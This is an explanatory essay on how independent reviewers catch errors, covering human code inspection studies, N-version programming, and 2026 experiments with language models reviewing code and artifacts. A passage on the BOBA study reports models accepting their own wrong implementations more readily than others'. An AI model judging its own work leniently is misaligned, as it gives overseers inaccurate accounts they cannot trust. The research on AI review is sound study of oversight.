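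A new session can help a model find its own error if the mistaken idea came from the earlier conversation. But a false fact learned in training is present in every session, so catching it requires a reviewer that learned something different.

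## How many human reviewers to use, and how independent they are

A second reviewer is useful only for the errors that the first one missed. If one reviewer finds a share *p*₁ of the errors in a document and another finds a share *p*₂, the share that at least one of them finds is

*p*₁ + *p*₂ − the share found by both.

The subtraction corrects for counting the shared errors twice. Suppose each reviewer finds half the errors. If they are independent, meaning that one finding an error doesn't change the chance that the other does, they will both find the same 25 percent. Together they find 50 + 50 − 25 = 75 percent. If they both find the same 40 percent, they reach only 60 percent together, so the second reviewer adds 10 points instead of 25 for the same amount of work. Each additional independent reviewer would find half of the remaining errors, so four would find about 94 percent, but real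 teams gain much less from their third and fourth members.

### The Lucent experiment

The best evidence on team size comes from a commercial project. *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) reports an 18-month study of developers at Lucent Technologies who were writing a compiler for telephone-switch software, which came to more than 55,000 new lines of code. For each piece of about 300 lines, the researchers randomly chose how to inspect it and drew the reviewers from a pool of 11 experienced developers.

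The researchers varied three things: the number of reviewers in a team (one, two or four, plus the author), the number of teams (one or two), and whether the author repaired the first team's errors before the second team started. Reviewers each searched the code on their own, without a checklist, and then met with the author. The researchers counted only errors that affected how the program worked, not matters of style.

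| Arrangement | Inspections | Errors found per thousand lines |
|---|---|---|
| One team of one | 7 | Fewer than one team of two |
| One team of two | 26 | No different from one team of four |
| One team of four (Lucent's usual practice) | 13 | No different from one team of two |
| Two teams of one, no repair between | 18 | No different from one team of two |
| Two teams of two, no repair between | 15 | No different from one team of four |
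| Two teams of one, repair between | 5 | No different from the same teams without repair |
| Two teams of two, repair between | 4 | No different from the same teams without repair in the same period |

The median over all 88 inspections was 12 errors per thousand lines. It was 18 in the first three months and 10 after that, which affects comparisons between arrangements because the researchers stopped using three of them early. They dropped single reviewers for finding too little, and repair between teams because it disrupted the authors' schedules without any visible benefit. With two teams of two, repair also doubled the typical wait before the last meeting, from 10 working days to 20.

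Porter and colleagues concluded that Lucent could probably cut its teams from four reviewers to two without losing anything. Working time rose with the number of reviewers, however they were divided into teams, so the smaller teams would save substantial time.

Their more detailed figures make this result puzzling. When reading alone, reviewers in teams of four found as many errors each, on average, as reviewers in teams of two, and teammates rarely found the same ones (the median overlap was zero). By the coverage formula, teams of four should have brought about twice as many errors to the meeting as teams of two. Porter and colleagues suggest that the larger teams lost some of these errors there, because they rejected more of the issues members had raised. Chance could also have hidden a real advantage, since only 13 inspections used teams of four and the results varied widely.

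An overlap of zero also doesn't show that the reviewers were independent. At 12 errors per thousand lines, an inspection of 300 lines finds three or four errors. When each reviewer finds only one or two of a larger number, their lists will often have nothing in common, even if they look for the same kinds of error. The researchers had hoped to use the overlap to estimate how many errors remained, but it was too small.

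In an early report on the same project, *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, Porter, Siy and colleagues (1994) thought that two teams of two were the most effective arrangement. Only 17 percent of the planned inspections were complete at that point, and the full data did not support their view, which illustrates the risk of relying on small samples.

### People, code and process

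Results varied widely within every arrangement. To find out why, Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997), in *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections*, modelled the number of errors found in each of the 88 inspections. The size of the code, the part of the compiler it belonged to and the presence of two particular reviewers explained about half of the variation. The number of reviewers, the number of teams and the repair policy together explained 3 percent, according to Porter and Votta, in *What Makes Inspections Work?*

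Part of this contrast is unsurprising, because longer code contains more errors and some parts of a compiler are harder to write than others. These factors reflect how many errors there were to find more than how well anyone looked for them. The comparison between the reviewers and the process is more informative. In the published analysis, the two reviewers account for about 18 percent of the variation, several times as much as the whole process. That figure is probably too high, because the researchers picked those two from a pool of 11 after seeing the results, but the plots of individual performance also show large differences. Some reviewers raised few issues of any kind, while others raised many that were mostly rejected by the meeting or treated as matters of style by the code's author.

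The same analysis weakens the one clear result about team size. Once the model accounts for the code and the two reviewers, team size makes no significant difference. One of the two, called Reviewer F in the paper, never happened to inspect anything alone. The seven single-reviewer inspections may therefore have done badly partly because Reviewer F was missing. Two reviewers are still safer than one, if only because a project can't always tell in advance which reviewers are good.

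### Several teams on the same document

In N-fold inspection, several teams inspect the same document independently, and one moderator merges their lists of errors and removes the duplicates. Martin and Tsai tried the method on user requirements documents in a pilot study, *N-Fold inspection* (1990). Porter and colleagues explain in their review that the method assumes one team finds only a fraction of the errors and that the teams don't find largely the same ones.

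In *An experimental study of fault detection in user requirements documents*, Schneider, Tsai and Martin (1992) had nine teams review a document containing a known number of planted errors. Individual teams found a small share of the errors, some did better than others, and merging their lists raised the share found.

A smaller experiment shows how much the benefit can depend on the teams. In *An Empirical Study on Software Error Detection* (So, Lim and colleagues, 1995), three pairs of people inspected the same four programs, which had 16 known errors in total. The inspections uncovered a 17th.

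| Team | Errors found | Share of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| A: a graduate student and an engineer with seven years' experience | 8 | 47% |
| B: two engineers with four years' experience each | 2 | 12% |
| C: two graduate students | 13 | 76% |
| All three together | 14 | 82% |

The average team found 45 percent of the errors and the three together found 82 percent. This is weaker evidence for N-fold inspection than it appears, because team C found 13 of the 14 errors by itself. Team A added only the new error, which a million random tests and several earlier readers had missed, and team B added nothing. The main advantage of using three teams here was avoiding the risk of having only team B. The members' experience would not have shown which team was best, and So and colleagues found no significant link between the hours a team spent and the errors it found.

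N-fold inspection with N teams costs almost N times as much as inspection by one team. At Lucent, two small teams found no more errors than one team with the same total number of people. This doesn't conflict with the N-fold results, because N-fold inspection adds reviewers, while the Lucent comparison kept their number constant. Together, the results suggest that dividing people into separate teams does little by itself to find more errors.

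### What meetings add

In design inspections at AT&T, Votta found that only about 5 percent of the errors first came up in the meeting, a far smaller share than Fagan had reported. In the Lucent experiment, the figure was 30 percent.

Design inspections had larger teams, which would leave fewer errors for the meeting to find, and reviewers may have prepared for them more thoroughly. *An Experiment to Assess Cost-Benefits of Inspection Meetings and their Alternatives* (McCarthy, Porter and colleagues, 1995) gives another explanation, based on asking developers how they worked. Some searched for errors beforehand and used the meeting to report them. Others read the code beforehand only to understand it and searched for errors in the meeting, as Fagan's method had originally intended. Meetings that included certain developers uncovered many errors that no one had found beforehand, whoever else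 was there.

Reviewers may not need a meeting to find the errors they first notice in one. McCarthy and colleagues reviewed the notes on 40 percent of the Lucent inspections and found that only 30 percent of the new errors followed from a visible discussion. Reviewers may have found the rest simply because they were looking at the code a second time.

They tested this idea with 21 graduate students in teams of three. For each document, a team had two sessions of up to two and a half hours, and used them in one of three ways. One document, a specification for a system that monitors water levels in a steam generator, had 42 known errors. The other, a specification for a car's cruise control, had 26. The table shows the average share of errors found, with the number of teams in brackets.

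| First session, then second session | Water levels | Cruise control |
|---|---|---|
| Read alone to prepare, then meet to find errors | 38% (1) | 15% (4) |
| Search alone, then meet | 29% (1) | 23% (2) |
| Search alone, then search alone again | 47% (4) | 42% (1) |

Overall, teams that never met found 46 percent of the errors, compared with 23 and 19 percent for the two kinds of team that did. These totals exaggerate the difference, because four of the five inspections without a meeting used the water-level document, where every method did better. Still, teams without meetings did better on both documents. Teams whose members first searched alone did about equally well in that search, and a second search alone then found more new errors than a meeting did. When teams met, about 5 percent of the errors that members had already found never reached the team's final list.

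Thirteen inspections by students are not much evidence, but later work supports the result. Porter and Votta report that inspections without meetings again found more errors when 27 professional developers were added to the 21 students. They found no particular errors that meetings were better at catching. In Johnson and Tjahjono's *Does Every Inspection Really Need a Meeting?* (1998), 24 groups of three reviewed software with and without meetings. Reviews with meetings took significantly more effort but did not find significantly more errors.

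Meetings did reduce false alarms in that experiment, and the participants preferred having them. The Lucent figures show why an author might prefer them too. Only 13 percent of the issues that reviewers wrote down while reading alone were errors affecting how the program worked. About half were false alarms, and most of the rest concerned style. The meetings removed 26 percent of all issues, leaving the author fewer to deal with. Nobody knows how many of the removed issues were real errors, because the researchers classified only those that reached the author.

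A group can reject a correct objection for bad reasons. The review by Porter and colleagues lists several known problems with meetings: people go along with the majority, keep quiet for fear of seeming stupid, leave the work to others or let one person dominate. The author or one other person can filter out false alarms by going through the merged lists, without a meeting of the whole team.

Meetings also cause delay. At Lucent, about two working weeks typically passed between the request for an inspection and the end of the meeting, although inspecting a typical piece of code took only six to seven hours of people's time (about 22 hours per thousand lines). When the company replaced meetings with a web tool that showed reviewers one another's findings almost immediately, early results suggested that the total time fell by about 25 percent without reviewers appearing to miss more errors.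 However, the tool makes reviewers somewhat less independent, because those who see what others have found may stop looking for the same errors or follow the others' lead.

### Separately written programs that failed together

Keeping reviewers apart prevents them from influencing one another, but they can still think alike. The best-known demonstration of this comes from people writing programs, not reviewing them.

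In N-version programming, several programmers write the same program separately. The computer runs all the versions and accepts the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, two will rarely be wrong at once, and the system will be much more reliable than any single version. Engineers used pairs of programs in the wing-flap controls of the Airbus A310 and in Swedish railway signalling. Cost limited the method for decades, but Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made extra versions cheap and that people are trying it again.

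Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They gave 27 students at two universities the same specification for a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor, and did not allow them to discuss the work. They accepted each program only after it passed its own set of 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million further tests and compared the results with those of a trusted version.

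Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But on 1,255 tests, two or more programs failed. If the failures had been independent, there would have been about 126 such tests, given the programs' individual failure rates. On two tests, eight programs failed.

About half of the 45 errors in the programs involved more than one version. Every shared error the researchers identified appeared at both universities, so the students had not simply learned the same habits from the same teachers. The specification was also an unlikely cause, because an earlier experiment had already exposed its ambiguities.

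Two examples show how people make the same error separately. The program had to compare angles, and four programmers compared the cosines instead. This is correct in exact arithmetic, but the cosine hardly changes near 0 and 180 degrees, so rounding can make two different angles appear equal. The program also had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of them is 180 degrees, or if it is 0 degrees because the other two points lie on the same side. More than one programmer forgot the 0-degree case.

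The same mistake still had different effects depending on the rest of the program. The mistake about straight lines caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, and the first version failed every time the second did. The cosine mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures per version, but it made two or more versions fail together on only eight tests.

Knight and Leveson stress that they tested one fairly small problem and that several versions may still be more reliable than one. They conclude that nobody should calculate the reliability of a multi-version system by assuming that the versions fail independently. The question stayed open for a long time, and Cai, Lyu and Vouk still called it debatable in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, which reports a later experiment.

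### Why separate work does not ensure separate errors

The simplest explanation is that some parts of a problem are harder than others for almost everyone. Knight and Leveson's programmers named surprisingly similar parts when asked what had given them the most trouble. Testing may add to the effect, because it is likely to catch careless slips but can miss misconceptions about unusual cases, so the remaining errors are more likely to be shared.

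Differences in difficulty also limit what extra reviewers can do, even when those reviewers have no contact and no common training. Suppose half the errors in a document are easy and each reviewer has a 90 percent chance of finding any one of them. The other half are hard, and the chance is 10 percent. Each reviewer finds half the errors on average. Both will find 81 percent of the easy errors and 1 percent of the hard ones, which is 41 percent of the total. Together they find

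50 + 50 − 41 = 59 percent,

almost the same as the 60 percent reached by the two reviewers with 40 percent in common. Four such reviewers would find about 67 percent, far below the 94 percent that independence predicts. Nearly all the easy errors are gone after two readings, and each further reader faces mostly hard ones.

The outcome reverses if the reviewers have trouble with different errors. Suppose one catches 90 percent of the first half of the errors and 10 percent of the second half, and the other does the opposite. Only 9 percent of the errors will be caught by both, and together they will catch 91 percent. Each reviewer still catches 50 percent, but two independent reviewers at that rate would catch only 75 percent together. This is the reason for giving reviewers different reading tasks.

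Knight and Leveson studied how people make errors, so applying their result to people who look for errors is an extrapolation. It seems reasonable for misconceptions, since a reviewer who also believes that comparing cosines is the same as comparing angles will probably approve the code. The four programs that So and colleagues used came from Knight and Leveson's collection, and the inspections fit the pattern, since team C also found every previously known error that teams A and B found. But with only 16 such errors, that much overlap would occur by chance about one time in ten.

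## Review by a second model

Two language models from different companies are trained differently, so each may catch errors that the other misses. But they have probably learned from much of the same text and may share its misconceptions. In experiments published in 2026, a second model often found new errors, but it is hard to tell how much this was because it was a different model and how much because it was a better reviewer. When models judged real mistakes that had survived the author's own tests, all of them did little better than chance.

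### Two reviews by one model, or one each by two models

Song's experiment used ten Python programs, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean, with five planted errors in each. Song compared ten ways of reviewing these artifacts and ran each one three times on all 30, for a total of 900 sessions. The score was F1, the same kind of average as in ProcessBench, but here of recall and precision (the share of findings that match a planted error).

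If an artifact has five planted errors and a review lists four findings, two of which match planted errors, the review's precision is 50 percent, its recall is 40 percent, and its F1 is 44.4 percent. Song calculated F1 for each review and then averaged, so the last column below cannot be calculated exactly from the two before it.

| Reviewer | What it saw | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
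| Claude Opus 4.6, same session | The conversation that produced the artifact | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, same session, second round | That conversation and its first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, new session | Artifact | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, new session | Request and artifact | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | Artifact | 27.5% | 39.8% | 32.1% |
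| GPT-5.4 | Request and artifact | 28.6% | 38.4% | 32.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Artifact | 29.2% | 29.3% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Request and artifact | 30.6% | 24.9% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Artifact | 34.2% | 23.9% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Request and artifact | 35.1% | 20.0% | 24.0% |

Fresh-session review scored only slightly higher than review in the original conversation (28.6 against 27.1 percent), and the difference was not statistically significant. Song's earlier paper found a clearer advantage, but it tested only the first of three runs, and that was the only run in which fresh-session review scored highest among Claude's four arrangements.

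This doesn't show that reviewing in the original conversation is harmless. Claude planted the errors in separate sessions, so the conversation that produced each artifact presumably contained no mistaken reasoning that a new conversation would exclude. When Khullar and colleagues had GPT-5 rate patches containing its own errors, a new conversation did help.

A second round in the same session made things worse, and was the only arrangement that scored significantly below fresh-session review. The prompt asked Claude to check again and focus on parts it had not mentioned, so some loss of recall would be unsurprising if Song scored only the second list of findings. But precision also fell. Song also reports that repeated rounds in an earlier experiment raised false alarms by 62 percent without improving recall.

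The main result is that a mixed pair of reviews, one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4, found more errors than two Claude reviews. In the first run, a fresh-session Claude review found 56 of the 150 errors and a GPT-5.4 review found 64, with 35 in common, so together they found 85, or 56.7 percent. Two fresh-session Claude reviews together found 64, or 42.7 percent. Even the mixed pair overlapped more than independent reviews would. By the coverage formula, independent reviewers with the same recall would have shared about 24 errors instead of 35, and found 64 percent of the total.

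GPT-5.4 found as many errors in one review as Claude did in two, so its ability alone might explain the mixed pair's advantage. A fairer comparison is between the mixed pair and two GPT-5.4 reviews, which Song could make on 29 artifacts. The mixed pair found 56.6 percent of the errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 52.4 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro, added to the mixed pair as a third reviewer, found only two more errors.

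The tutorial results are a better hint that using a different model as the reviewer matters. All six arrangements with an outside model scored between 30.1 and 42.1 percent on the tutorials, while Claude's four scored between 17.4 and 24.5 percent. Even Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap model with the lowest recall overall, did better than Claude on the tutorials Claude had written, and general ability can't easily explain that. On code, however, Claude in a fresh session did best.

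The scoring may have put Claude at a disadvantage, though. A program matched findings to planted errors partly by shared keywords, and the error descriptions were in Korean. In the first run, 20 of the 30 fresh-session Claude reviews were in English, while the other reviews were mostly in Korean.

Song also looked for the effect in published data from an older benchmark, with 900 responses by GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B. Recall was 0.5 points higher when the author model and Claude 3 Opus each reviewed a response than when the author model reviewed it twice, which is not a detectable difference.

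An outside model also adds its own false alarms. Song used keywords to attribute 187 of 1,995 false alarms by outside models to gaps in the models' knowledge. In 136 of these, the model had apparently said that a tool or feature in the artifact did not exist.

### Which model writes and which reviews

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, tested Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 as both writer and reviewer on 116 programming-contest problems. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft but could not run code. It had to return a complete program, either the unchanged draft or a corrected version. The researchers used hidden tests to judge whether programs were correct.

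| Writer | Reviewer | Right before review | Right after review | Wrong drafts fixed | Right drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |

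GPT-5.5 gained a lot from reviewing its own programs, even without running them. Having Claude review them instead produced only six more correct programs. Claude got 104 programs right when it reviewed GPT-5.5's drafts and 106 when it wrote the programs itself, so the drafts gave it no measurable help. The combination also cost about twice as much per problem as having Claude write the program alone ($0.44 against $0.23).

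The net-effect formula explains much of the asymmetry. Claude's drafts contained only ten wrong programs and 106 correct ones. A reviewer that fixes three of the ten does net harm if it breaks more than 2.8 percent of the correct ones. GPT-5.5 broke 12.3 percent of Claude's correct programs, compared with 7.2 percent of its own. Even at the lower rate, it would have broken about eight of Claude's programs while fixing three.

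The instructions probably contributed to this. The reviewer had to return a whole program, so it never had to decide first whether the draft contained an error. Fagan's inspection meetings kept that decision separate from repair. In one case, GPT-5.5 replaced Claude's working method for finding a running median with one that failed the tests. Xiang and colleagues suggest asking the reviewer to decide whether to intervene before it writes anything.

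Some of the fixes had nothing to do with reasoning. In one, Claude only removed formatting marks that had kept the testing software from reading GPT-5.5's program. The results also come from one pair of models on short, self-contained problems. Xiang and colleagues note that they cannot separate the effect of the roles from the gap in ability between the two models.

### Judging mistakes that survived testing

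Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, tested newer models on real errors made by coding agents. The agents worked through series of 20 requests taken from the histories of 140 Python projects, with each request building on the code left by the one before. After an agent submitted its work on a request as complete, hidden tests checked it.

For the review experiment, the researchers took 109 wrong implementations by each of ten models and paired each with a right implementation of the same request by the same model, from another attempt. Every model then judged all 2,180 implementations without knowing which model had written them. Reviewers could write and run their own tests before they accepted the work, rejected it or abstained. The last column below shows how often a reviewer both rejected the wrong implementation in a pair and accepted the right one.

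| Reviewer | Wrong implementations accepted | Right implementations rejected | Pairs told apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 18.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 88.9% | 2.8% | 9.7% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 90.5% | 1.2% | 3.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 92.4% | 3.5% | 6.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.9% | 1.2% | 6.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 94.4% | 1.2% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.8% | 1.6% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.6 | 54.9% | 41.5% | 12.9% |
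| GPT-6.1 | 41.6% | 57.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 8.6% |

Seven of the reviewing models were lenient and accepted 77 to 95 percent of the wrong implementations. The three GPT models were stricter, but they also rejected 41 to 58 percent of the correct ones. Averaged over all the models, 53 percent of the verdicts were correct, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

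Strictness did little to help the GPT models tell right implementations from wrong ones. GPT-6 Astra rejected nearly the same share of each. If it had rejected implementations at random at that rate, it would have judged both members correctly in about a quarter of the right-wrong pairs and both incorrectly in about another quarter. It judged both correctly in only 8.6 percent of pairs, so it must usually have given both members the same verdict. Its verdicts seem to have depended more on the request than on the code.

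The reviewers could not see the hidden tests that defined a correct implementation. A model had written each specification from the tests, and three models had checked that nothing important was missing, but no person had yet reviewed the specifications. Cuadron and Gupta had models examine all 4,787 requests that the agents had failed, and these models concluded that in 795 cases the hidden test was stricter than the specification or conflicted with it. That count covers more than the reviewed pairs, but if some of those pairs had the same problem, a reviewer could not have had a good reason to reject those implementations. However, another model or attempt had passed almost all of the failed requests, so the available information was usually enough for at least some attempts to succeed.

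The hidden tests also covered behaviour from earlier requests. In one project, request 8 was to add three markers that a programmer can put above a function to turn it into a command. Each marker worked by itself. Request 9 was to make them work in combination, and it did not mention using them alone. GPT-5.6, which no longer had the conversation about request 8, redesigned the markers so that two of them did nothing by themselves. Its own tests passed, but two hidden tests from request 8 failed. A reviewer who read only request 9 could easily have approved the change.

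Running tests did not make up for the missing information. The reviewers ran working tests of their own in 94 to 98 percent of reviews, but those tests failed the wrong implementation and passed the right one in only 2 to 13 percent of pairs. In an earlier part of the study, four models wrote tests from the specifications alone, and the developers' correct code passed 30 to 56 percent of these test sets. Such tests check the model's reading of the request, which may be wrong or stricter than what the developers needed.

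These results look very different from those of Khullar and colleagues, where GPT-5 rated working patches above failing ones in 99 percent of pairs. A rating can show a small difference in confidence that a verdict hides. The errors in the BOBA study were also probably harder to find, because the agents had usually tested their work before submitting it and removed the mistakes those tests reveal. The study therefore gives a reasonable estimate of what AI review adds after an agent has tested its own work, but a poor one of how many errors review finds in an untested draft.

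### Judging their own mistakes

The same experiment gives some of the best evidence on whether models overlook their own errors, because the errors were real and nothing in the files named the author. The three GPT models accepted 68 to 82 percent of their own wrong implementations and 37 to 52 percent of other models'. They also rejected fewer of their own correct implementations, 14 to 34 percent compared with 45 to 61 percent. These differences nearly offset each other, so the models were more lenient towards their own code but not much worse at telling correct code from wrong code. They may simply have favored code that reflected their own interpretation of the request.

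Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 91 percent of its own wrong implementations and 75 percent of those by other models. This looks more like author blindness, but Opus 5.5 was also the best at programming in the study, so its errors may have been harder for any reviewer to find. Of the other six lenient reviewers, two were slightly more lenient towards their own errors and four showed no clear difference.

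A different model would therefore reject more of the author's errors in some cases, but a GPT reviewer would also reject many more correct programs.

### What a reliable rejection achieves

Cuadron and Gupta also measured how often agents could repair failed work when given reliable outside information. After a failed request, they told the agent only that verification had failed and gave it one chance to repair the work. Five models repaired between 29 and 45 percent of their failures. When the message also named the failing tests, GPT-5.6's repair rate rose from 30.0 to 46.4 percent, and Kimi K3's from 29.5 to 46.8 percent.

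The name of a failing test is less precise than the location of the error, but it shows which behaviour is wrong. One repair round with the tests named helped GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 about as much as three rounds with the bare message. More than half of the errors still remained after that one round, so these agents had difficulty fixing errors as well as finding them.

Sending one message after each failed request raised the average share of series that ended with every hidden test passing from 51 to 59 percent. A real reviewer would also raise false alarms, so the researchers sometimes sent the same message after correct work. When GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra continued the conversation in which they had written the code, about 98 percent of these unnecessary repairs left it working. In a new conversation, they broke something more often, in about 7 percent of cases for GPT-5.6 and 4 percent for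 GPT-6 Astra.

The two versions also differed in other ways, but the result fits Fagan's and Myers's advice to leave repairs to the author. An author who still has the original conversation knows what the code has to preserve.

False alarms still add up over 20 requests. On a subset of 100 series, GPT-5.6 completed 44 percent without outside checks and 60 percent with perfectly reliable ones. When the checks also rejected half of the correct submissions, completion fell to 47 percent. The strict reviewers rejected about half of the correct implementations and missed 40 to 55 percent of the wrong ones, so they would probably help very little as outside checks.

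### Errors that different models share

Kim, Garg and colleagues studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), mostly on multiple-choice questions. According to Song's summary, when two models on one leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. If they had picked at random among three wrong options, they would have agreed 33 percent of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. A better reviewer's remaining errors may therefore be more like those of the model it reviews.

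Two models' errors could be correlated even without shared training, because some wrong options are more tempting than others to any reader. Knight and Leveson's programmers similarly made the same mistakes at two universities. Whatever the cause, agreement between two models is weaker evidence that an answer is right than agreement between independent judges would be.

Coding agents also tend to fail on the same tasks. In the BOBA study, all ten models failed 44 of the 280 series on the first attempt, and all ten completed 46. If the models had failed independently, fewer than one series would have fallen into each group. When two models both failed a series, they first failed at the same request 44.6 percent of the time, compared with 5.4 percent expected by chance. Hard requests explain some of this overlap, and so do unfair tests, since many models will fail a test that checks for something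 the specification never mentions.

Reviews written by AI also resemble one another. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.1 and Claude reviews of 60 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference with the conference's own reviews. The researchers converted each review into a list of numbers representing its meaning and wording, then measured how similar reviews of the same paper were. On a scale with a maximum of 1, the AI reviews averaged 0.882 and the conference's averaged 0.811. The gap was larger when they compared only the sections on weaknesses and questions, so similar summaries of the paper don't fully explain it.

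Some of the similarity comes from stock phrases. GPT-5.1 used "if not, can you comment on" in 13.3 percent of its reviews, while the most common phrases in the conference's reviews appeared in fewer than 1 percent of papers. These figures don't measure how many errors the reviewers found in common, since two reviews can word the same error differently or use similar language for unrelated ones.

Scores from different AI reviewers had a correlation of 0.49 with one another but only 0.15 with the human scores, so AI reviewers seem to share standards that people do not. This could be a reason to include a person among the reviewers, though it doesn't show whose standards are better. Baumann and colleagues also cite a survey at another conference in which participants preferred AI reviews on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors, but thought the AI reviews were more likely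 to contain technical errors of their own.

### Discussion among models

Human reviewers found no more errors by meeting than by working separately, although meetings removed some false alarms. The evidence on models is less direct, because most of it comes from questions with a single answer. Huang and colleagues found that a majority vote over separate answers beat a debate among copies of GPT-3.5.

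Hu's *One Axis, No Brake* examines why discussion can fail. A model answered a multiple-choice question, saw how several others had answered, and could then change its answer. It saw their choices and sometimes their confidence, but no arguments. A change does harm if the original answer was right. Any filter meant to block harmful changes therefore has to recognize which original answers were right, and a model that could do that reliably would have little need for the discussion.

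Hu measured how well signals such as the model's stated confidence and its internal activity separated its right answers from its wrong ones. A signal's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For six families of mostly small open models, the best signals scored between 0.64 and 0.89. In Hu's simulations, a signal would need to score about 0.96 to prevent groups from settling on wrong answers.

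The members' initial answers largely decided a group's final answer. On a test built around common misconceptions, groups ended with the right answer 71 to 100 percent of the time when most members started with it, and at most 32 percent of the time when most started with a wrong one. Increasing the group size from six to 24 made no difference. Groups of different models scored 60 to 66 percent, although their best member alone scored 71 to 77 percent. When a minority had the right answer to a hard question, the majority usually outvoted it.

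These results may overstate the danger for reviews. A group answering a question has to settle on one answer, while reviewers can keep every finding any of them makes. The others then can't outvote a single reviewer who notices an error, but false alarms also stay on the list. Discussion could help remove these, though it might remove real errors from the list too.

Song describes a small pilot in which a worker, a verifier and a director took turns. The later stages could see the earlier conclusions and only confirmed them. Hu likewise found that models abandoned right answers about 2.2 times as often when the other models were unanimously wrong as when the others disagreed among themselves. So if models discuss their findings, it is probably safer for each to list its own before seeing the others'.

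## Checklists and assigned reading tasks

The organizer of a review can ask reviewers to simply look for errors, answer a checklist of questions, or produce something from the artifact, such as a set of test cases. In experiments with people, checklists did no better than unguided reading. Tasks that required producing something often did better than checklists, but not always. The evidence from models is less direct, because most researchers who varied the reviewer's task were studying something else.

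### One specification read in three ways

Suppose the shop that sells notebooks specifies how to calculate a bill:

1. A notebook costs 4 euros.
2. Orders of fewer than 10 notebooks are full price.
3. Orders of more than 10 notebooks get a quarter off.
4. Delivery costs 5 euros, but is free for orders of 40 euros or more.

In unguided reading, the reviewer gets these four lines and a request to find errors. How to search is up to the reviewer.

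A checklist adds questions such as "Does the specification cover every case?" and "Is every amount clearly defined?" The right answer to both is no, but a hurried reader can answer yes without working anything out.

A reader given the task of calculating the bills for 9, 10 and 12 notebooks would find two errors in the specification. Nine notebooks cost 36 euros, or 41 with delivery. The reader can't calculate the bill for 10, because neither line 2 nor line 3 applies. Twelve notebooks cost 48 euros before the discount and 36 after it, but line 4 doesn't say which figure counts towards free delivery, so the bill could be 36 or 41 euros.

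Another kind of task is to check the whole document for a single class of error. A reviewer might list every sum of money in the specification and say how to calculate it. This would expose the problem in line 4 but probably not the missing rule for 10 notebooks. Neither task would reveal that the shop had meant to charge 6 euros for delivery, because nothing in the specification conflicts with a charge of 5 euros.

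### Active design reviews

The idea of giving reviewers tasks goes back at least to *Active Design Reviews* (Parnas and Weiss, 1985). Parnas and Weiss worked on a US Naval Research Laboratory project to redevelop the flight program of the Navy's A-7E aircraft. They thought conventional design reviews gave reviewers too many documents and made nobody responsible for any particular part. Reviewers who were unsure of their job could avoid embarrassment by saying nothing.

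Parnas and Weiss reversed the roles and had the designers question the reviewers. Each reviewer received a questionnaire on one aspect of the design, chosen to suit their expertise, and could answer it only by studying the document. Experts on the aircraft's devices checked whether the design's assumptions would still hold if the Navy replaced a device. Programmers who were good at logic checked whether the design was consistent, and Parnas and Weiss thought it might even help if they knew little about the devices. The designers then read the answers and discussed them with the reviewers in small meetings.

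For each function in the design, reviewers had to answer "Which assumptions tell you that this function can be implemented as described?" If the questionnaire had asked only whether there was such an assumption, a reviewer could have said yes without reading anything. For example, one function reported whether the system was in a given mode, and the designers had written down the assumption that mode changes were instantaneous. If they had left it out, a reviewer looking for the relevant assumptions should have asked what the function would report halfway through a change.

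Because a questionnaire covers only what its writers thought to ask, Parnas and Weiss also had a few people review the design as a whole. They reported finding many more errors than a conventional review would have, but they gave no counts and ran no conventional review for comparison.

### Checklists against unguided reading

Porter, Votta and Basili ran the best-known comparison of the three methods in 1995. They put 48 graduate students into 16 teams of three. Each team inspected two requirements documents, the water-level and cruise-control specifications that McCarthy and colleagues also used. Some teams read without guidance and some used a checklist. In the other teams, each member followed a different procedure for finding a particular class of error.

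Teams with assigned tasks detected errors at a rate roughly 35 percent higher than the other teams. Checklist readers did no better than unguided ones. Readers with assigned tasks found more of the errors their tasks covered, without missing more of the others.

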